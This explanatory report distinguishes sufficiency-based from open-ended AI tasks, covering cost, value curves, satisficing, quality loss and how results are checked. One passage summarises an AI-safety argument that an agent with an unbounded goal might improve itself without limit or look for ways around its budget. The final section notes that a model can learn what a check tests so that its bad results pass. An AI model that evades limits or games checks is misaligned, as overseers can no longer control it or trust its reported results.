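# Sufficiency-based and open-ended AI tasks: deciding when a model is good enough

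## Which AI tasks can be finished, and which can always be done better?

Companies use large language models for many kinds of office work, and these tasks differ in how much a better result is worth. Some tasks reach a point where they are complete and extra skill adds nothing, while others have no such point, or none that any person or program has come near.

When a customer moves house, a firm might use a model to change her address in its database. The completion criterion, meaning the condition that makes this one job count as done, is that the right field of the right customer's record contains the new address as she gave it, and nothing else has been altered. Once the record meets that condition, a more capable model cannot make it more correct. A stronger model can have a better chance of meeting the criterion in awkward cases, such as when two customers have the same name, or an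 email mentions both addresses without making clear which is the old one. Over ten thousand updates, that could be worth a lot. But the gain is in reliability (the share of jobs on which the model meets the criterion), which cannot exceed 100%.

The other job is to write the argument that a lawyer will make in court. A stronger model might find a closer precedent, foresee the other side's best reply, or cut a weak point that would have hurt the lawyer's credibility with the judge. However good the draft is, the client would probably still want a better one. If the opposing lawyer also has a strong model, part of the draft's value depends on its being better than the other side's.

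The address change is a *sufficiency-based task*, meaning that once its result meets a stated condition, further improvement adds little or no value. The court argument is an *open-ended task*, meaning that its result is worth improving at every level of quality anyone can now reach. A *mixed task* has a minimum that the result must meet, but quality above that minimum still adds value. The line between mixed and open-ended tasks is not sharp, since even a brilliant court argument fails if it cites a case that does not exist. The field has no agreed terms for these categories, so this report uses these as working labels.

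### What there is to choose from

The distinction matters partly because people use different models at different prices. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and the laboratories that make them also sell smaller, faster and cheaper ones. In *What Happens When AI Stops Being Artificially Cheap*, Miessler (2026) lists Anthropic's Haiku, OpenAI's nano models and Google's Flash among these lower tiers.

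AI labs usually charge by the token, which is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Anand, who tracks model prices, estimates that the whole of Harry Potter is roughly a million tokens. Labs set separate prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes. According to Tunguz (2026), an investor, at the end of July 2026 OpenAI charged $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with $0.20 and $1.20 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Newer models have come out since, but this 25-fold difference shows how much the choice of model can affect cost.

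Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated that they trail the most capable models by less than a year, and a few months later Miessler put the lag at about three months. They can also be very cheap. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) found that the open-weight Qwen 3.5, at $0.10 per million input tokens, matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, at $3.00, on selected benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers, so matching on a few of them is a weaker result than performing equally well at work.

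An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop: it takes a step, such as a database query, reads the result and chooses the next step. Updating the customer's address is a small job for an agent. The price of a token is a poor guide to the price of a job finished by an agent, because agents read and write far more than chatbots do and the amount varies between runs. DoiT, a cloud-services company, cites a preprint by Bai and colleagues in which agents on coding tasks used up to 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code, and usage varied up to 30-fold between runs.

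### The clearest version of the distinction

In *Commoditizing Intelligence*, a newsletter essay online by April 2026, Sergey Alexashenko proposes that two contradictory accounts of the AI market are each true of different kinds of work. In one, customers always want the latest model because it gives the best results. In the other, open-weight models are a few months behind, so whatever a customer does today will soon cost a tenth as much.

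Alexashenko writes that some jobs have a clear cap on performance, such as filing a health insurance claim, extracting data from a receipt or submitting immigration paperwork. Customers will first get these right with frontier models and then switch to cheaper ones. Other jobs have "no skill cap". Examples include designing a fun video game, writing an oral argument for court, defending an application against hackers (or breaking into one) and writing a tweet that gets attention today. Many of these jobs are competitive, and for those a user more or less has to buy the best model because opponents will. Alexashenko adds that the competition can be indirect, since a tweet competes with everything else people could be reading.

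The essay then sorts white-collar work into "defined success", "hybrid" and "no skill cap", across thirteen groups of occupations. Four of them, shortened, look like this:

| Occupation | Defined success | Hybrid | No skill cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and compliance | Filing forms, tracking deadlines, checking citations | First drafts of contracts from a playbook, memos on settled issues | Negotiation, litigation strategy, oral argument |
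| Sales and support | Tidying customer records, generating quotes, order-status messages | Account research, tailored outreach | Negotiation, winning back a customer who is leaving |
| Software and security | Calling other programs, routine code, unit tests | Debugging existing code, code review | Product architecture, defence against live attackers |
| Healthcare | Billing codes, referral paperwork, prior authorization | Draft assessments of common cases | Difficult diagnosis, treatment strategy |

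The table supports what is probably the essay's most useful claim, that a single job can include both tasks that can be finished and tasks that can always be done better. A lawyer may spend the morning checking citations, which can be finished, and the afternoon preparing for a hearing, which could continue until time runs out. So a forecast that cheap models will take over "law", or that they won't, has no clear meaning. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives a reason to look at the tasks within a job. It argues that automation's effect on wages and employment depends on which tasks it removes as well as how many. When automation removes an occupation's simpler tasks, the remaining work is more complex and less expert workers lose out. The paper's distinction between simple and expert tasks is not the same as the one between finished and unfinished tasks, but it also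 divides the tasks within an occupation.

The sorting deserves only limited trust and is best read as a set of plausible illustrations. Alexashenko says an AI produced it on request, and the essay doesn't report the AI's instructions, a second sorting for comparison, or any check by people who do the work. All thirteen groups have entries in all three columns, but this is weak evidence that every occupation includes both finishable and open-ended tasks, because the AI was asked to split each kind of work this way and would probably have filled the columns regardless. The essay gives examples of "hybrid" tasks but doesn't define the term. Some individual entries are also open to dispute. Unit tests (small programs that check whether other code works) are listed under defined success, although a more thorough set of tests catches more bugs. Difficult diagnosis is listed under no skill cap,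 although a doctor who has correctly identified the disease has finished answering that question.

Alexashenko concludes that the leading laboratories have plenty of room to defend their profit margins. That conclusion depends on how much paid work falls into each category, which the essay doesn't estimate. Miessler starts from a similar split but emphasizes that perhaps 95% of real use, such as summaries, data extraction and drafting emails, does not need a frontier model. Miessler presents that figure as a guess. Both could be right if the remaining 5% pays very well.

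### What a measured version looks like

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at MIT, reports more than 60,000 ratings of model outputs on over 6,000 kinds of text-based work. People with experience of the job in question scored each output from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would view it. A 7 meant that the output was minimally sufficient and usable without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better than that. Across 41 models, 60% of outputs were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least average, and 27% were superior.

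All three figures describe the same outputs. The first is relevant to a firm that needs correct customer records, while the last, which is less than half as large, is relevant to a firm that has to beat other firms in court. The average includes older and weaker models, so none of the three fairly represents what the best models can do now. The study also doesn't establish which bar each job calls for, because the raters applied the same three to everything. Legal work had the lowest rate of minimally sufficient outputs, 49.8%, against 69.0% for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. This may only show that legal work is hard, not that it is open-ended, because the legal category mixes different kinds of work and the figure uses the lowest of the three bars.

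There is some evidence that stronger models produce better results on open-ended tasks. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), expert graders scored what models wrote on their own for consulting and data-analysis tasks, and the grades rose with the amount of computation used to train the model. But when people did the same kind of work with a model's help, the quality of the final product stayed about the same whichever model they used. So even when a task leaves room for improvement, a stronger model may not improve the result, depending on whether it works alone or assists a person.

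### Older and parallel names

*Task performance*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Oregon, summarises a similar distinction by the psychologist Ivan Steiner, who studied how groups work and separated "maximizing" tasks from "optimizing" ones. Getting a raft down a river in record time is a maximizing task, and choosing the ideal path through the rapids is an optimizing one. Maximizing tasks are close to what this report calls open-ended tasks. Optimizing tasks differ from sufficiency-based ones because they require the best available answer, while a sufficiency-based task requires only one that is good enough.

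In AI safety, the contrast concerned what goals a very capable machine should be given. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, contrasted a system that carries out its users' short-term goals with one that plans for the long term and runs "self-directed, open-ended operations", and suggested that the first might be safer. *The advantage of not being open-ended*, a 2018 essay, describes completion in nearly the same terms as are used now. It argues that nothing stops a program told to improve a chess program as much as it can from first improving itself without limit, whereas a program given a task like a chess puzzle, with a budget and a test for a "sufficiently good solution", has a place to stop. One reader replied that the budget alone would not help, because a program whose goal has no upper bound would look for ways around the limit. This debate is about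 how a machine behaves when its goal has no end, while the commercial one is about what a customer gains from a better result. The two are separate, since a customer can benefit from every further improvement in a result even when the agent has strict orders to stop after an hour.

In January 2025, the technology analyst Evans drew a commercial version of this distinction. *Are better models better?* separated work where quality is a spectrum, such as images or marketing copy, from work where "the answer is not better or worse: it's right or not right". Evans could not use a language model at all for the right-or-wrong jobs, because the models of the day made errors that a user could find only by redoing the work. A little over a year later, Alexashenko drew nearly the opposite lesson, expecting the same sort of job to be perfected first and then become cheap. The two agree fairly well on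 which jobs are right-or-wrong, and what changed in between was mostly how often models get them right.

Economists have a similar idea. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assigns each task a "reservation quality", the level at which a model becomes usable for it, so better models unlock more tasks. The address and the argument differ in whether more quality is worth having beyond that level, which reservation quality doesn't measure.

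The most common phrase is now "good enough", but it leaves out what the model is good enough for. Miessler uses it, as does Raffel, who suggests in *When will language models be good enough?* that small open models may already have reached that level for some coding work. Tunguz also uses it, but makes an exception for software architecture and security design, where the best model is worth its price. Alexashenko lists both of these tasks as having no skill cap. "Open-ended" has too many meanings. Mertens and colleagues apply it to any output without a single correct form. By that usage, a message telling a customer that her parcel has shipped is open-ended because it can be worded in many ways, even though the task is finished once she knows.

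### Three decisions that turn on it

The first decision is whether to deploy a model. For address changes, the firm needs to know how often the model gets a record wrong on the cases it will actually handle, and what a wrong record costs. For the court argument, the firm has to compare the model's draft with what it would otherwise have taken into court, because no error rate would answer the question.

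The choice of model also depends on the type of task. If a cheap model already updates nearly every record correctly, paying 25 times as much per token adds very little, but for the argument even a modest improvement might be worth the money. General rankings do little to show which situation a firm is in. The World Economic Forum advises companies to test models on the specific job, because the tier that leads the public leaderboards may come third on it.

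Finally, whoever publishes the results decides what to report alongside the score. A buyer who reads that a model updated 98% of records correctly knows most of what there is to know, provided the test records resemble their own. A 60% success rate on legal arguments is of little use to the buyer unless the report also explains what counted as success.

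## What exactly makes a result sufficient?

A graph can show how the address change differs from the court argument. The horizontal axis is the quality of the result, q, where quality means whatever the person who wants the result cares about, such as accuracy in a record or persuasiveness in an argument. The vertical axis is V(q), how much a result of that quality is worth to that person. The line on the graph is the task's value curve.

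Three shapes are enough for most purposes:

- **A step.** V(q) = 0 if q is below the bar b, and V(q) = 1 if q is at or above it. The address change has this shape, because a record with one wrong digit in the house number still sends the parcel to a stranger.
- **A curve that flattens.** V(q) = 1 − 2^(−q/2). Every two extra points of quality halve the distance to the most the result could ever be worth. The minutes of a routine meeting might behave like this: the names and decisions matter a lot, and better prose matters very little.
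- **A curve that keeps rising.** V(q) = q/10. Every extra point adds the same amount. The line need not be straight, since a curve can rise more and more slowly without ever nearing a ceiling.

With the bar at 6, and in arbitrary units, the values are:

| Quality q | Step | Flattening | Rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.8 |
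| 10 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.2 |

Raising quality from 6 to 12 adds nothing to V(q) on the step, about 0.11 on the flattening curve and 0.6 on the rising one. A sufficiency-based task has a step, or a curve that is nearly flat where the result meets the completion criterion. An open-ended task has a curve that is still clearly rising at the best quality anyone can reach. A mixed task combines the two, for example with V(q) = 0 when q is below 6 and V(q) = q/10 when q is 6 or more.

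Tasks with a flattening curve are hard to classify because the curve never becomes completely flat. If a perfect result is worth $10, going from 10 to 12 on the quality scale adds about 16 cents, and hardly anyone would bother. If a perfect result is worth $1 million, the same improvement adds more than $15,000. Two tasks can therefore have curves of the same shape but belong in different classes, because more money depends on one of them.

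This suggests a test. Suppose the person already has a result that meets the criterion, and knows that it does. Would they give up anything for a better one? This could be money, an hour's wait or something else, since a client who cannot afford a better argument may still want one. The person has to know that the result is good, because otherwise they might pay just to be surer of it, which would be paying for reliability and not for a better result. Taken literally, "anything" is too strict, because somebody might pay a cent for tidier minutes, so it is more sensible to read it as "anything that matters to them". That makes the test vague in the same place as the phrase "little or no value" makes the definition vague.

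### A reason to stop looking

The best-known theory of "good enough" comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) objected to the economists' picture of a person who ranks every possible outcome and then calculates which action leads to the best one. Simon saw no evidence that people do this when a choice is at all complicated, and suggested a simpler payoff of 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. Choosing this way can take much less effort. In two chess positions Simon examined, looking eight moves ahead for each player might involve about 10^24 legal sequences, but searching only for clearly good positions cut the number to fewer than 100.

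Simon's main example doesn't fit his own payoff, which looks like the step in the table. A person selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything more as satisfactory. Simon himself raised the objection that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. One of his replies was that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Another was that the step can fairly approximate a flattening curve if each extra dollar matters less to the seller than the one before.

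By the payment test, selling a house is not a sufficiency-based task. A seller with an offer of $16,000 would pay something to raise it to $25,000. Their value curve keeps rising, and the bar only determines when to stop waiting. Simon's appendix shows how to derive such a bar from the curve, by setting today's acceptance price equal to the amount the seller can expect by refusing today and choosing well afterwards. If tomorrow brings the last offer, equally likely to be $14,000 or $18,000, the seller should refuse anything under $16,000 today. Better prospects tomorrow would raise that figure, even if the value curve stayed the same.

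A result can meet a bar of this kind even when a better result would be worth more. A firm might tell its staff to accept the first legal draft that passes a checklist. That could be a good rule, given what lawyers' time costs, but the client would still benefit from a better draft. Simon's chess example comes closer to real sufficiency. A player who finds a forced checkmate usually plays it without looking for another, and loses nothing because the game has no result better than a win.

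In Simon's account, the bar also rises when people easily find satisfactory options and falls when they struggle to find one. His 1953 draft of the paper had three grades, with "very satisfactory" above "acceptable", which is closer to a mixed task. Simon's work gives good support to the claim that people decide by using bars, but much less to the claim that a particular bar is a fixed fact about a task.

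### The cost of only just passing

Factories have used bars for a long time. An engineer specifies a tolerance, inspectors measure each part, and parts outside the range fail. Pattipati (2013), in *ECE6161 Robust Design for Quality*, a set of course slides, points out that judging a factory by its share of rejects implies a step: every part inside the range counts as equally good. The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi thought this was a mistake and proposed a quadratic loss instead:

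L = k(y − m)²

Here y is the measured value, m is the target and k converts the squared deviation into money.

In *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering*, Maghsoodloo, Ozdemir and colleagues give the example of a resistor that should measure 5 ohms, give or take 0.10. If a resistor at the very edge of that range causes a loss of 30 cents, the loss in dollars is 30 times the square of the deviation in ohms. A resistor of 5.099 ohms then causes a loss of 29.4 cents and passes inspection, while one of 5.101 ohms causes a loss of 30.6 cents and fails. The inspector therefore separates two nearly identical resistors, and groups the 5.099-ohm one with a perfect resistor that causes no loss.

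Taguchi's formula also gives a factory a reason to make its parts more alike even if it has no rejects, because the average loss is k[σ² + (μ − m)²], where μ is the average measurement and σ² is the variance. *Robust quality* (Cannella, 2001), a summary of an article by Taguchi and Don Clausing, reports their worry that managers with a tolerance to meet will settle for being inside it, and may even widen it to avoid spending money on corrections.

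The argument holds only to the extent that results inside the accepted range cause real losses. Maghsoodloo and colleagues give an example with two suppliers of cable. The customer requires a strength of at least 1,400 pounds per square inch, and every sampled cable from both suppliers passes. Taguchi's method nevertheless gives an average loss of $3,855 per cable for one supplier and $2,701 for the other. The difference comes from assuming that a cable at the minimum strength causes a loss of $5,000 and that the loss is inversely proportional to the square of the cable's strength, so a cable twice as strong as required still causes a loss of $1,250. If cables that pass never break in use, the true loss is zero for both suppliers and the old pass-or-fail rule was right. Finding out whether that is the case requires data on what happens to the cables in use.

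Taguchi's objection is strongest where quality varies continuously and someone has set a cutoff. A rule that customers must get a refund within ten days is an example, since the eleventh day is hardly worse than the tenth. The address change is different, because a nearly correct address doesn't help the courier. Even Taguchi's resistor has an end point, since nobody can improve it once it measures exactly 5 ohms. He objects to how sharp the cutoff is, which leaves open whether a task can be finished.

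### When a result has several qualities

So far q has been a single number, but most results are good or bad in several ways at once. The Japanese quality researcher Noriaki Kano based a theory of products on this idea. In *Attractive Quality and Must-Be Quality*, Kano, Seraku and colleagues (1984) surveyed consumers about television sets and table clocks and sorted the products' features into categories. "Must-be" features annoy customers when missing but please them little when present. "One-dimensional" features please customers more the better they are. "Attractive" features please customers when present, but nobody complains when they are missing.

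In the court argument, the citations have to be real (must-be), the reasoning can always be more persuasive (one-dimensional), and a forgotten precedent that transforms the case would be a bonus (attractive). Kano's scheme therefore supports the idea of a mixed task and shows why passing a bar on one quality is no evidence about the others. The surveys used to sort qualities into these categories are less dependable than the idea. Chapman and Callegaro (2022) found the method's validity "suspect on several counts" and warned that it may put features in the wrong category with fewer than 200 respondents. A firm that asks a dozen users which parts of an AI-written report are essential should treat the answers as a starting point.

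Simon avoided trading one quality off against another by setting a minimum for each and counting a result as satisfactory only if it reached every minimum. The criterion for the address change works the same way, because correct text does not make up for changing the wrong customer's record.

Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, similarly define tasks for machines as goal states to reach and failure states to avoid. They add that a designer can imitate degrees of success with several pass-or-fail tasks. If finishing within two minutes is enough but finishing within one is better, the designer can add a second task with the shorter deadline. This could seem to undermine the distinction between sufficiency-based and open-ended tasks, because with enough pass-or-fail tasks any rising curve becomes a series of steps, and every task looks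 like a bundle of sufficiency-based ones.

Sufficiency-based tasks still differ from open-ended ones in having a highest useful level of quality that can be reached. The address change has only one level. For the court argument, a designer could keep adding levels (better than a junior lawyer's draft, then a partner's, then the best in the city), and the client would value each one.

Steiner's division of group tasks into maximizing and optimizing ones helps less than its terms suggest, because either type can have an end or lack one. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) describes maximizing tasks as aiming at quantity and optimizing tasks as aiming at quality. A group solving a problem with one right answer is optimizing, and it is done when it has the answer. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck say that some problems have a "eureka effect", where people recognise the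 correct solution as soon as they see it. The raft crew in the rapids is also optimizing, but it may never know whether a better path exists. A maximizing task can have an end too, for example if a firm wants forty names for a mailing list and has no use for more.

### When rivals set the bar

Some results have value only in comparison with somebody else's. The value curve then has a second input, the quality of the rival's result, r. Economists who study contests often use a simple formula in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. With quality in place of effort, and a prize worth 1, this gives:

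V = q / (q + r)

Suppose a lawyer's argument has quality 8 and the opponent's has quality 2. The lawyer's argument is worth 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8. If the lawyer's argument stays the same but the opponent's improves to 8, the lawyer's is worth 0.5, and if the opponent's reaches 24, it is worth 0.25. Other contest formulas use the difference between the two sides instead of the ratio and give different values, but the argument still loses value as the opponent's improves.

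The formula also shows that extra quality can add little value even in competitive work. Against an opponent fixed at 2, raising the argument from 8 to 18 lifts its value only from 0.8 to 0.9, so a lawyer facing a weak opponent who will not improve could reasonably stop. But no fixed level of quality is always enough, because the level needed depends on what the opponent does, and the lawyer may not find that out until the hearing. The same is true of chess, where a win is a clear step in value but how well a player must play to win depends on the opponent.

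In court, the facts limit what skill can achieve. *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (2001) models a lawsuit in which success depends on both the defendant's actual degree of fault and each side's effort. If the facts decide nearly everything, the client's benefit from better arguments levels off early, but both sides have reason to keep spending when effort decides a lot.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* offers some evidence from a real market. Claude models haggled over participants' belongings on their behalf and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In a parallel experiment that Anthropic kept secret from the participants, some were represented by the company's strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others by its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. People with the stronger model got objectively better outcomes. At least part of that advantage probably came at the other party's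 expense, since a higher price for the seller is a higher cost for the buyer, though a better agent might also find trades that suit both sides. The result is only suggestive, because the average deal was worth about $22 and Anthropic sells both models.

The same job can include tasks with a clear end and tasks whose payoff depends on how the work compares with a rival's. In sorting office work, Alexashenko names cybersecurity as the clearest case in which relative quality matters continuously. Yet fixing a known hole in a program is finished once the hole is closed, while keeping attackers out is ongoing because they will look for another. Similarly, a competitive bid has to beat other bids, but Alexashenko puts the table showing that it meets each of the buyer's requirements under defined success.

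### When the model stops improving first

If a firm switches to a stronger model and the results are worth no more than before, the old model was not necessarily good enough. If V(q) is the value of a result of quality q, and Q(c) is the quality that a model of capability c produces, then a little more capability adds value at the rate V′(q) × Q′(c), which is the worth of extra quality times the extra quality that the capability produces. This product is zero when V is flat, because extra quality adds no value (a ceiling on value), but also when Q is flat, because extra capability adds no quality (a ceiling on performance). In the second case, the old model's results may still have been inadequate.

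*Model intelligence is no longer the constraint for automation*, a newsletter essay written after the release of GPT-5, gives an example of a performance ceiling. A user asks a model for slides for a board presentation. Good slides depend on the company's strategy, how long its money will last, what happened at the last meeting and which topics the directors would rather avoid. Much of this information is in inboxes and people's heads. According to the essay, a model ten times as smart with the same limited information would probably make slides that were a bit better but not great. The chief executive would still pay for better slides, but the model can't produce them from the information it has.

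This is a thought experiment, and one reader of the essay fairly objected that people also get vague and incomplete instructions, and use their intelligence to work out what is missing. A more capable model might do the same, ask the right question, or search the company's files, so some of what looks like a lack of information could be a lack of ability. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* found that people's work was about as good whichever model helped them, which is firmer evidence of a performance ceiling. It would be odd to infer from this that their clients had no use for better work.

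Group work has the same pattern. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck consider a problem that each person has a 50% chance of solving. Adding a third person to a group of two noticeably raises the group's chance of solving it. Adding one to a group of twenty barely changes that chance, although the solution is worth just as much.

A firm can tell the two ceilings apart by improving the result without using a stronger model. It can give the model the missing documents, or have an experienced employee rewrite the slides, and see whether the recipient values the new version more. If so, the ceiling was on performance, and the firm should spend money on information or people before buying a stronger model. If the recipient doesn't value it more, the slides were already sufficient.

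### A tax return, a translation and a summary

If an employee has one salary and no deductions, a tax return with the right figures in the right boxes cannot be improved. The owner of a small company has lawful choices about what to deduct and when to report income, and a return that saves another $500 is worth about $500 more. Alexashenko makes the same distinction, listing standard tax forms under defined success and complex tax strategy under no skill cap. In theory, the owner's return also has a limit, the lowest tax the law allows, but in practice it may be impossible to know whether a return has reached it. The owner's return is a mixed task, because it must be accurate and lawful before any saving counts. The tax authority cares about its accuracy but gains nothing from the saving.

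When a translation is sufficient depends on the purpose of the text. Alexashenko counts adapting template text for another country as defined success where "fidelity matters more than style". A warning to disconnect the power before opening a machine is similar. Once everyone who reads the translation would disconnect the power, a more elegant version adds nothing. A novel is different, since publishers commission new translations of classics that already have accurate ones. The translation of an email confirming a delivery date with a supplier is finished when the date is clear, but if the email is meant to rescue a contract, the tone of every sentence could matter.

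Summaries are the hardest tasks to classify by name. Suppose a model condenses a sixty-page report on a supplier's finances for two managers. One only wants to know whether the supplier has broken the terms of its loan, while the other has to decide whether to buy the supplier. If the summary answers the loan question clearly, the first manager would pay nothing for a better one, but the second would pay a lot for a version that included a risk the model had missed. The same summary from the same model therefore has two value curves. Simon allowed for this by giving each member of a group a separate payoff and requiring a result to satisfy every member. A single summary for both managers would therefore have to answer the loan question, and the second manager would still benefit from improvements to it.

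The curve can also change for the same person. If the first manager learns the next morning that a competitor is bidding for the supplier, the summary will no longer be enough, even though it is as accurate as before.

Whether a result is sufficient depends on who wants it and on their situation, including what they will use it for and who they are competing against. Calling a *task* sufficiency-based is a shorthand that works when nearly everyone who requests the task wants it for the same reason. For example, almost anyone who asks for an address change wants their parcels to arrive. People request summaries for too many different purposes for the shorthand to work, so a company choosing a model for its summaries has to find out who reads them and what those readers would do with better ones.

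## Is a sufficiency-based task the same as an easy or checkable one?

The address change is a sufficiency-based task. It is also easy, and a colleague can check it in seconds by comparing the record with the customer's message. These properties often occur together, but none implies either of the others, and they matter for different decisions. If value stops rising once a result is good enough, there is no reason to pay for a better one. If the task is hard, weaker models may not manage it. If the results are hard to check, a firm may not know which are good, or may spend as long checking the work as it would have spent doing it.

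Every combination has examples:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency-based, cheap to check | Sorting a list of names | Proving a named theorem |
| Sufficiency-based, costly to check | Recording a patient's history at a routine visit | Diagnosing a rare disease |
| Open-ended, cheap to check | Speeding up a carelessly written program | Speeding up a program that experts have already tuned |
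| Open-ended, costly to check | Writing a passable essay | Writing an essay that changes an expert's mind |

A named theorem is settled once someone has a valid proof, although mathematicians may still welcome a shorter one. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, so finding a proof was hard. Checking a proof can take little effort, because a computer can verify every step if the proof is written in a formal language. Translating a proof into such a language used to take people years, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models did it for Fermat's theorem in 30 hours. A person then only has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem.

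A patient's history is complete when the notes contain everything relevant that the patient said and nothing that they didn't. More elegant notes would be no more useful to the next doctor. But if the model leaves out an allergy the patient mentioned, nobody can tell from the notes alone. To find the mistake, someone has to listen to the whole consultation again, which could take longer than writing the notes.

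Making a program faster can be an open-ended task even though the result is easy to check. A stopwatch shows which of two versions is faster, and a company that runs the program millions of times a day saves money with every further improvement. If the program runs once a night and finishes long before anyone arrives, more speed has no value, so here too the classification depends on the user. Writing an essay is usually open-ended as well, because a better essay is usually worth having, but it can be hard to check, since two careful readers may disagree about which of two essays is better.

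The difficulty of an open-ended task also depends on the quality required, unlike the difficulty of proving a theorem. Almost anyone can write some essay, but nobody can write the best possible one, so the two essays in the table are the same task at two levels of quality.

People probably confuse the three properties because they tend to go together. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, estimated how easily models could learn 17,951 work tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and receives a score for each attempt. They had an AI model rate the tasks on eight scales, including how objectively someone can verify the result, how much the cases vary and how long the chain of decisions is. Data entry keyers scored highest of all occupations, at 76 out of 100. The ratings mostly rose and fell together across the scales,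 and a single underlying factor accounted for 69% of the variation. Some of that agreement may be artificial, since the same model gave all eight ratings at once and its overall assessment of a task could have influenced each of them. None of the scales measures whether a better result is worth having, so a high score isn't evidence that a task can be finished.

### Right answers and visible mistakes

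Evans distinguished right-or-wrong questions from work where "better" is a spectrum, and treated the visibility of mistakes as a separate matter. A draft email from a chatbot may contain errors, but the person who asked for it will see and fix them. Evans thought generative AI had caught on early in software and marketing because mistakes there are generally easy to see or test for, and because there isn't necessarily a wrong answer. For software, the first reason must matter more, since a program can be wrong.

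Evans's main example was a question with a right answer. Evans asked ChatGPT how many elevator operators the US census counted in 1980, which was 21,982. ChatGPT gave a specific wrong number, and it kept failing even with the right document and directions to the right place in it. Evans could discover the error only by looking up the figure.

The model in that test is long out of date, but a user who doesn't already know the figure still can't tell a newer model's right answer from a plausible wrong one. An image of the relevant row of the census table would help, because the user could check the answer against it at a glance. How hard an answer is to check therefore depends partly on what the model supplies with it. It also depends on who is checking, and Evans limited the complaint to subjects where the user is not an expert.

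Evans's spectrum is broader than the class of open-ended tasks. Evans illustrated it with pictures that four successive versions of the image generator Midjourney made from the same prompt. The pictures got better each time, but a firm that needed one for an internal notice might have been satisfied with the second.

### What other writers mean by "open-ended"

Papers about testing AI often use "open-ended" to describe the format of the answer, much as Mertens and colleagues do. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) call a task closed-ended if the model has to pick from a fixed set of options, and open-ended if it has to generate something new. By this definition, Evans's census question is open-ended as asked, but would be closed-ended if it came with four numbers to choose from.

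Research on agents uses "open-ended" in another sense. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, turned published papers into 100 research tasks. The agent is given the earlier findings and the remaining puzzle, but not the paper's solution or conclusions. Seventy of the tasks are "open-ended discovery" tasks, in which the agent has no computable measure of its progress. The other 30 are "target-anchored", with a metric to improve or a human record to beat.

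This division is based on how results are checked, and it can be the reverse of the division based on value. Many of the target-anchored tasks are probably open-ended in this report's sense, because beating the record by more is usually worth more. Some of the discovery tasks, such as reconciling findings that seem to conflict, may have an end, because a correct explanation of the conflict would settle the question.

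The study also shows that checking can take a lot of work when there is no number to compute. For the discovery tasks, Fei and colleagues had a second agent judge whether the first agent's process was rigorous and consistent, not whether it reached the published conclusion. They gave the judge the code, logs and data as well as the final report, because a report can include a result that the code never produced. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge's agreement with the experts about which failures had occurred was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that read only the transcript, in a single pass, reached 0.53. Even the better judge can't establish that a finding is true, because careful research sometimes reaches a wrong conclusion.

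Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. But a task can be both, like speeding up a program, or neither, like taking a patient's history. A likely cause of such a gap is that laboratories can train models on millions of attempts when a computer can score them. If so, the gap depends on how hard the work is to check, and models should improve quickly at speeding up programs, even though that work is open-ended, and more slowly at taking histories. Part of the gap could also come from measurement, because progress is harder to see when results are hard to check. Fei and colleagues' benchmark can't show whether checking explains the gap, because its two groups of tasks also differ in scientific field and in the kind of contribution they call for.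 Fei and colleagues therefore report the two groups' results separately and never compare them.

### When the check and the criterion disagree

A check is the test, rubric or reviewer a firm uses to judge whether a result meets the completion criterion. It is easy to confuse the check with the criterion when the check is cheap and automatic. Suppose a program checks address changes by looking up each new address in a postal database. It will accept a real address that the model has put in the wrong customer's record, and it will reject a correct address in a building too new to be in the database.

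Both errors affect the measured pass rate. If p is the share of results that meet the criterion, a is the share of good results that the check accepts, and f is the share of bad results that it accepts, then:

pass rate = p × a + (1 − p) × f

If the check accepts 98% of good results and 50% of bad ones, a model that gets 90% of records right will have a pass rate of 93.2%, and one that gets 80% right will have 88.4%. The check makes both models look better than they are and shrinks the 10-point difference between them to 4.8 points. This assumes that the check's acceptance rates are the same for both models. A model that has learned what the check tests may get more of its bad results accepted.

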